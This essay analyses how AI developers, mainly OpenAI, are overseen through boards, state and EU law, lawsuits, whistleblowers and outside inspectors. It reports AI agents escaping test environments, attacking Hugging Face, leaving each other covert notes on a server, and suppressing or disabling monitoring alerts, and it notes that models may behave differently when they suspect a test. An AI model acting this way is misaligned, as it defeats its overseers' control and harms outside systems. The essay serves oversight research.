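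OpenAI may soon face the same pressures. It now plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The nonprofit will keep the sole right to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to any amendment that would materially weaken the shares' rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contract will also remain in force after the company goes public.

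### A veto over evidence that management prepares

A committee that can stop any release depends on the company for most of what it knows when deciding which ones to stop. In 2024 Caputo described how warnings were supposed to reach OpenAI's board. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case on to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders then chose what to do, subject to the board's veto. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members after consulting the board, and the rules did not protect them from dismissal. If the team saw a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. OpenAI has since dissolved the Preparedness Team, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

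Even honest people lose information along such a chain. Suppose 20 of a developer's next 100 releases have a serious flaw, and three groups in turn must pass on word of a flaw before the committee hears of it. If each group passes on 80 per cent of the flaws it hears about, the committee learns of about ten. If it then stops nine in ten of the releases it knows to be flawed, it prevents about nine of the 20. Stopping every release it knew to be flawed would prevent only one more. If each group passed on 95 per cent of the flaws, the original committee would prevent about 15.

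The power to veto a release also changes what managers want to tell the committee. A manager who expects a bad test result to delay her launch by two months has a reason to fix the flaw early, but also to describe it as minor or put off the test until after the launch. An outsider can't tell which is happening from the number of vetoes, because a committee that never stops a release may be overseeing a careful company or one that withholds problems from it.

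The committee can partly protect itself by refusing to approve a release until it has seen enough. The company then has to show that the model is safe, and the committee doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. If Kolter asks for the results of a test that nobody has run, somebody has to run it before the launch. The delays that followed the committee's requests for data may therefore be better evidence of its influence than the two formal requests, although some of the delays may have been routine.

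This works only for questions someone thinks to ask. A well-informed director might have asked in June 2026 whether OpenAI's test environments were isolated from the internet. She would have been much less likely to ask whether agents were leaving each other notes on a server for software packages. She would have learned about the notes only if an engineer who had seen them told her or someone working for her read the logs.

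Caputo proposes giving a company's internal safety teams some of the protections that independent government agencies have. The teams would report directly to the board, which would confirm their members. Management could not freely dismiss them, and their budget would not depend on the company's growth. He admits that this would slow decisions and divert money from developing useful products. It also might not be enough in a crisis like that of November 2023. But it would give directors evidence from people whose jobs did not depend on the executive they were checking. OpenAI's nonprofit could partly do this without a new law by using its existing right to staff from the company and letting the committee choose those staff and direct their work.

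## What can governments demand and punish?

OpenAI's safety committee depends on the company's managers for most of its evidence. Governments can legally require a company to report certain failures and fine it if it doesn't. Three laws do this for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the EU law. The table shows the position in December 2026.

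| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, since January 2026 | Not until January 1, 2027 | Yes, since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| What must developers report? | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the model |
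| How fast? | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Does it cover internal deployment? | Yes, in the framework and the risk summaries | Yes, in the framework | Partly: purely internal models are mostly outside the Act, but the Code covers the development of models that go on sale |
| What may officials demand or inspect? | The reports and summaries; no right of inspection | The reports and registration details; no right of inspection | Documents and further information; access to the model to evaluate it, including source code |
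| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws face opposition from President Trump, who signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He prefers voluntary standards, which the heads of six large technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

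### Which failures the laws cover

Under the text published by the California Legislature, incident reports and internal-risk summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from the public records law. Developers may write more candidly if competitors and journalists can't read what they submit. But outside researchers can't read it either, so they can't point out what is missing. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies.

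An incident has to be very serious to count as a critical safety incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. In the final text, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law firm ZwillGen summarises the duty as covering behaviour that "materially risks" such harm, which is broader than the statute's wording.

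The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but it could still be reportable under a separate category in California's law, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A lawyer for OpenAI could dispute nearly every one of these points, so the law may not have required a report on the best-documented AI incident of the year.

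The EU's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack by a model. This rule may not cover the attack, though, because the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that carried out most of it.

In all three places, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. As the Medicare case showed, that can be weeks after it happened.

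Only the EU gives officials something like an inspector's access. The Commission can ask a developer for any information it needs to judge whether the company has complied. That could include monitoring logs, but officials would have to suspect that the logs were worth reading. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Refusing either the request or the evaluation can itself lead to a fine. California's emergency office has no such powers under SB 53.

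### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists several subjects the framework must cover, including internal governance, the protection of unreleased model weights and incident response. The law doesn't specify which safeguards to use, and the developer decides how strict to be on each subject.

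When developers write their own rules, officials don't have to work out the best safeguards for a technology that the companies understand better, and the rules can change as quickly as the models. A developer can also relax its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The first public dispute over this mechanism came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards on such models, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards and had probably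 broken the law.

OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines a high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded the same. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

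The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense. A model that can write attack code but loses track of a long task is less able to carry out a plan of its own than one that can work for days. Still, the company wrote the unclear rule, and it published its interpretation only when a stricter one would have delayed a product. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, so outsiders don't know whether officials found OpenAI's explanation convincing.

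A developer has a reason to write its commitments vaguely if vague wording helps it in such a dispute. Suppose developer A promises that outside testers will try to break its safeguards before every release, while developer B promises only that it "may" invite them. Each releases ten models in a year and skips the outside tests for two of them. Although they behaved the same way, only A has broken its framework, twice, and could face a fine.

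Critics accuse OpenAI of moving in B's direction. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and points to four differences. Unlike the older document, the new one does not provide for stopping further development of a model that reaches a critical capability. The older one has OpenAI work with third parties on evaluations and safeguard stress tests, whereas the new one says the company "may solicit and obtain input". The older one makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. It also applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly concerns models released to customers.

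The last difference matters most for failures that outsiders can't see. The new document still has to cover internal use, because SB 53 requires it. But it is easier to prove that a developer broke a detailed promise about an internal model than a general one.

There is a reasonable case for having two documents. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, and its pause on Astra suggests the older rules still affect its decisions. A company may sensibly put only what it is sure it can deliver into the document that prosecutors will read, and keep more ambitious rules elsewhere, because it might delete some of those rules if they were all enforceable. The narrower document probably gives the state less to enforce, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has become less careful in practice.

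The older promises still have some legal force because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. A company therefore can't freely advertise safeguards it has abandoned. But the Assembly's analysis notes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a developer can more easily claim good faith when the rule is ambiguous.

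A legislature could require specific minimum safeguards so that developers would gain less from promising little. But officials would then need to know enough to choose those safeguards, the difficulty SB 53 was written to avoid.

### The fines compared with the cost of care

In the deterrence example, care cost the developer $200 million a year, and a penalty imposed only for detected failures had to reach $40 billion to make care worthwhile. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a detected failure led to one fine of that size, care would save the developer an expected $5,000 a year.

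The EU's maximum fine depends on the developer's worldwide revenue in the previous year. If that revenue was $60 billion, the maximum would be $1.8 billion. The example requires a fine of $40 billion, about 22 times as much. With a fine of $1.8 billion, care would be worth only $9 million a year in avoided fines. For the maximum to reach $40 billion, the developer would need revenue of about $1.3 trillion.

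The EU's fine looks like a much stronger deterrent if officials punish carelessness itself. An inspector with a 50 per cent chance each year of recognising a careless developer needed a penalty of only $400 million, less than a quarter of the EU maximum in this case. The EU maximum would also cover the $80 million penalty that deterred frequent small incidents. The main thing the Commission lacks is the inspector's chance of recognising carelessness. California would have to prove 400 separate violations to reach $400 million, and its officials have less access than the Commission's to help find them.

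The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. If our developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing all sales there for three months would cost it $3 billion in revenue, more than the largest fine. A withdrawal would also cut off European businesses that rely on the model, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would order one.

### What officials did after the Hugging Face attack

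Besides the AI statutes, officials can use older laws against deceptive business practices and public hazards. These laws apply to AI companies whether or not they have released the model. State attorneys general turned to them after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI together. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they told the company to preserve all documents about the incident, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe. A letter alone can't force a company to stop testing, but a company that destroys records after such a warning risks court penalties. The Pennsylvania announcement also wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which was an internal prototype. Officials who work from public accounts can easily get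 such details wrong.

Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry. Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, say that the FTC opened its investigation after the attack and that such inquiries can take years. Axios reported in September that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it may have had a different cause.

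California has taken the matter furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and at the end of September served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. On November 16, less than four months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, the state sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation.

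In the suit, the California Attorney General claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models. The Attorney General also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with a community. According to the suit, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

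California wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the company and the Foundation would together owe $400,000. But California courts can count violations by the number of people misled. If 100,000 customers were misled, that method would bring the total to $500 million, more than the inspector's penalty in the example.

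California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. If that is right, the figure would be the clearest sign so far of how many failures had stayed hidden from the public.

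The number is hard to interpret, though. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks. If an agent that leaves a note on a forbidden server counts once, and so does a swarm that breaks into another company, the total is a poor measure of the danger. There is also no public figure for how many test runs produced the 80 cases. One million runs would mean one case per 12,500 runs, and ten million would mean one per 125,000. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That is fair as a count, but it could suggest that the others were comparable. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe, and the state points to the break-in at the Australian health portal in response.

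OpenAI objects that California has singled it out. The complaint names no other developer as a defendant, although models from Anthropic and Meta also got into systems they should not have. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The size of the Hugging Face attack would be a legitimate reason to start with OpenAI.

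Part of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that the suit cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Very few outsiders could have discovered that. If the disclosure helps the state win, other developers may publish less, unless the court gives OpenAI credit for volunteering the information.

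### What a lawsuit can bring to light

The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has told the investigators. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office says that detailed questions went unanswered, so it doesn't know the full scope of the problem (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give many briefings without handing over any internal messages.

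A lawsuit gives the state a stronger tool called discovery. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened.

OpenAI chose what to put in its August report, and the state could now ask for what the company left out. The records behind the 80 cases would show how serious each one was and how long it took someone to notice. Messages from late June could show who decided the test did not have to stop, and what they knew. The Foundation is also a defendant, so the state could ask what the safety committee heard before the attack. OpenAI has not made that public.

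Discovery could also settle a conflict over when OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned only after Hugging Face informed it. That doesn't quite fit OpenAI's own report, in which one of the company's tools raised the July 19 alert. The original alert and the messages around it would show how much the company had worked out on its own.

The chair of OpenAI's safety committee had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which is how the public learned that the committee had twice requested a delay. OpenAI had not published the requests, and no law required it to.

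Discovery has limits even when a judge enforces it. It can't produce a record that nobody kept, and an agent's break-in may go unrecognised in logs that neither side thinks to request. Courts often seal trade secrets, so the state may learn things that the public and other overseers do not. Detrow and Myrow also note that the case could settle before trial, and much of the evidence might then never come out. Discovery also comes long after the failure, whereas OpenAI's voluntary report, despite its gaps, appeared within about six weeks of the attack.

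The suit could also affect OpenAI's future conduct. Ho says a judge could order the company to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would probably take notice. The court would need someone with access to the monitoring records to tell it whether the company had complied.

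## Can employees tell overseers what the company does not?

California may eventually obtain, through discovery, the messages that OpenAI's staff wrote in June 2026, but those employees could have told an overseer the same things at the time. An internal team knew about the agents' message board by about May 26, ten weeks before the public heard of it. A member of that team could have described the board in a phone call, while an inspector might have needed days with the server logs to find it.

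In the earlier invented example, a developer had 100 failures, of which staff noticed 70 and the company disclosed 14. Staff therefore knew about 56 failures that no overseer had heard of. If employees told an overseer about a quarter of these, overseers would know about 28 failures instead of 14, and the penalty needed to make care worthwhile would fall from about $71 billion to about $36 billion. Employees can't report the 30 failures that nobody noticed.

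Each employee also sees only part of what happens. An engineer who finds an odd note on a server may not know whether another team has already dealt with it, or whether it matters, so the person she tells has to be able to judge that. When OpenAI's own on-call staff saw the message board on June 27, they advised that there was no need to stop the test. A state lawyer who received an anonymous email about notes on a package server would probably not have judged their importance any better.

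Employees have reasons to keep quiet, too. Their contracts forbid them to disclose confidential information, and many own company stock that could lose value. If the company wants to punish someone for talking, it can often find another reason to give. Safety researchers handle confidential information every day, so many have probably broken a rule about it at some point. A court can't easily tell whether the company would have dismissed them for that alone.

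### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 and the EU's whistleblower directive restrict retaliation against whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would do so across the United States.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general; a federal authority; a manager; another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
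| EU directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders | A breach of the AI Act | A company's internal channel; a public authority; the public, under certain conditions |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | AI security weaknesses; violations of federal law; failures to deal with a danger to public safety | Federal officials; Congress; a manager |

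None of the three lists a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient. A safety researcher in San Francisco can lawfully tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she tells METR the same facts. The EU directive lets a company hire an outside firm to run its internal reporting channel, so an evaluator could lawfully receive reports if the company appointed it. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries and may do little for someone with a Californian contract.

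SB 53 also leaves out many people who might come across a failure, such as a recruiter who reads a worrying email. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, but a developer can do many dangerous things without breaking a law.

SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove for the employees it covers. An employee who sues has to show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

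Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors at least once a quarter what came through it. At OpenAI these reports should reach the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who receives what the company's board regularly receives. But a quarter is longer than the 46 days that passed between May 26 and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

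Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and its paperwork suggested that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the press reported this, OpenAI removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the promise was mutual. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), a Hungarian report on the change, quotes the company's apology and its assurance that it had never taken anyone's earned shares. Even if that is true, such a threat can still silence people.

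The change let former employees criticise OpenAI but not reveal confidential facts. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They wanted an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise.

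OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Senator Schatz's office asked the company in a letter who its whistleblower channels reported to. The answer matters because a hotline run by managers is of little use to someone complaining about those managers.

Some whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports that they alleged OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent disclosures the law protects.

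### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were safety researchers Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

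OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it accuses the three safety researchers it fired of repeated violations that went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says its investigation found more than the three had described in an open letter about their dismissal. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

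All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Neither Korbak nor Balesni thinks OpenAI's stated reasons are the whole explanation. Korbak says he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. He later said that part of him hoped it was only "a badly executed investigation" by people short of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

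OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, traces the dismissals to a leak investigation. On September 1, the news site The Information had described a technique that made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model harder to read. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside safety researcher.

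Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had worked on METR's investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Balesni also says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt. OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

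Contact with outsiders seems to have played some part in the dismissals. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link them to METR, but in its first statement, reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company mentioned work involving an external evaluator. It is still unclear whether that contact broke a rule the three knew about, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct.

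OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. The disappearing messages hurt both sides, because they could have shown whether there was a leak. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### What fear does to an overseer's information

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know which rule the three broke may avoid anything similar to what they did.

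Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer is hiding a serious failure. If there is one, five employees know about it, and each has a 30 per cent chance of telling the overseer within a year. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. After a year of silence, the overseer could therefore lower its estimate from 20 per cent to 4 per cent.

If fear reduces each employee's chance of speaking to 5 per cent, all five will keep quiet 77 per cent of the time, and the same year of silence lowers the estimate only to 16 per cent. An overseer that didn't know the staff were afraid would still estimate 4 per cent and might inspect another company instead.

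This calculation assumes that the five decide independently. But they would all hear about the same dismissal, so they might well all stay silent.

Employees can be outspoken in public and still tell an overseer little. In September 2026, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. More than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development. The California Attorney General quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. These statements show that people close to the work are worried, but an inspector couldn't use them to decide which server to examine.

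### Safer ways to talk

OpenAI could easily reduce the uncertainty by publishing clear rules. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the three employees' request that the company explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and he calls the quality of those rules "a key early test". Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considers especially likely to leak.

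Anthropic's employees at least know what they may tell METR, but the exception for architectures could keep METR from learning about an important danger. Balesni and Korbak were worried about architectures that would let models reason without writing their thoughts down, and an employee can't fully explain that concern without discussing architectures.

A law could go further and let employees legally report safety concerns to approved evaluators as well as to the attorney general. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential. Employees could then report to people with the expertise to understand their concerns, but more people would learn the company's secrets, and a dishonest employee could disguise a leak as a safety report.

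A protected channel to a board committee keeps the secrets inside the company. The committee would have to run it without managers, who could otherwise punish employees for using it. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the company's human resources department had earlier given him a formal warning for sharing a security memo with the board, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

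Someone also has to check the reports. If 200 arrived in a year and each took half a day, that would be 100 days of work. One full-time employee could do this, but OpenAI's committee of part-time directors could hardly manage it without staff.

An overseer that suspects employees are afraid to speak up can ask all of them an anonymous question. A technique called randomised response protects employees even if somebody later matches the answers to names. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers yes, and if it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she has seen a serious failure that the company kept from the overseer.

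Suppose 240 of 400 employees answer yes. About 200 would have tossed heads, so the other 40 or so yeses came from the roughly 200 who answered truthfully. This suggests that about a fifth of the staff have seen such a failure, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. No single yes proves that the employee who gave it saw a failure. But the overseer doesn't learn what went wrong, or whether everyone saw the same failure.

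To learn what a company doesn't disclose, an overseer needs to interview employees without managers in the room. It should interview everyone on a team, so that a manager can't guess who raised a problem from the list of interviewees. Interviewing 40 engineers for an hour each would take one interviewer about a week.

Companies worry that employees who talk to overseers will give away trade secrets. Reuters reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed a proposal to have company employees observe embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside a developer for weeks or months. Watching evaluators handle source code might prevent leaks, but an observer in an interview would discourage the employee being interviewed from saying anything her managers wouldn't like.

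Even after interviewing an employee privately, an evaluator may need the developer's attestation before publishing what the employee said. An attestation is the developer's formal confirmation of a fact the evaluator could not establish independently. The interview is still useful because the evaluator learns where to look. If an engineer mentions that agents are leaving notes on a server, the evaluator can ask for that server's logs and use them as evidence without naming her.

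## What must an inspector see to judge internal safety work?

The access an inspector needs depends on the claim she wants to check. For example, if an engineer tips her off about notes on a server, she can make little use of the tip unless she can read that server's logs.

### What each kind of access can check

Suppose a developer lets an AI agent maintain its internal code and tells a regulator that this is safe. That claim combines many smaller ones, and the inspector needs different material to check each one.

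The simplest kind of access is querying, in which the inspector sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. She could leave a password in a file, ask the agent to tidy the file, and see whether it uses the password. This checks the claim that the agent leaves passwords alone in situations like those she tries. It can't show that the agent also does so when it thinks nobody is looking, because a model may behave differently if it has reason to suspect a test, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out. The version she queries also has to be the one the company uses. Before GPT-4 came out, the team that later became METR could query early versions of it but had no access to the final model and could not fine-tune any version (adjust it with further training). *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that the team therefore lacked the access it needed for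 a proper evaluation.

An inspector who can examine a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while working on an input) can learn more than one who can only query it. With the weights, she can fine-tune the agent until it stops refusing, then check the claim that it can't write working attack code, as opposed to merely declining to. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not. But the weights don't show whether the company's monitoring software was running alongside the agent.

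Training data and code show what the developer rewarded. An inspector who reads the code might find an error like Anthropic's, mentioned above, which partly rewarded a model for what it wrote in its private reasoning. She could therefore check a developer's claim that it never rewarded a model this way. But clean code wouldn't show that the agent has no bad habits, because models also learn things that nobody meant to teach them.

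An inspector needs logs to find out whether the monitor ran on all of the agent's sessions in March. She can compare the list of sessions with the monitor's output and look for gaps. A comparison like this would have revealed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Logs and incident records are less useful for judging whether the engineer who received an alert understood it, since a ticket marked "resolved" may look the same either way.

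To check whether a company has the clear escalation procedure it claims, the inspector has to talk to its engineers. She can ask four of them separately whom they would call about an alert at two in the morning. If they give four different names, the company doesn't have a clear procedure. However, the engineers can't tell her how often the company's AI agent misbehaved without anyone noticing.

Finally, the inspector can sit in on decisions. If a developer claims that its safety staff can delay a launch, the best evidence is seeing them do it. Her presence may make the managers more patient than usual, though, and she can't tell from a meeting whether the test results presented there are correct.

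### Scales for access and assurance

Levels of access to a model are usually named for how much of its internals an outsider can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and co-authors. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to read activations and fine-tune the model.

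Charnock and colleagues combine these with information about the model to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Brundage and colleagues' similarly named AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, instead describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it means | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information about the model | Minor updates; new models that pose little risk |
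| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the evaluation's result |
| AAL-1 | The best practice of early 2026: auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system | A starting point for all frontier AI |
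| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted, but can't yet rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

An evaluator with AL3 access could know a model thoroughly and still have to rely on the company's account of who monitors it. Conversely, an auditor who reads incident records and interviews staff may learn a lot about a company's practices without querying a model.

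An outsider who sees only documents can judge whether the company's argument is sound but can't check the facts behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels of access match the three standards the Code mentions, from "best practice" to "more innovative" processes. They treat time as a separate part of access. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

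Companies have practical reasons to grant less access. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to infer a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities. One who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access. Hackers target evaluators as well. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and that it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these risks by borrowing methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire. Evaluators can also run some analyses of a model's internals through a controlled interface, without holding a copy of the weights.

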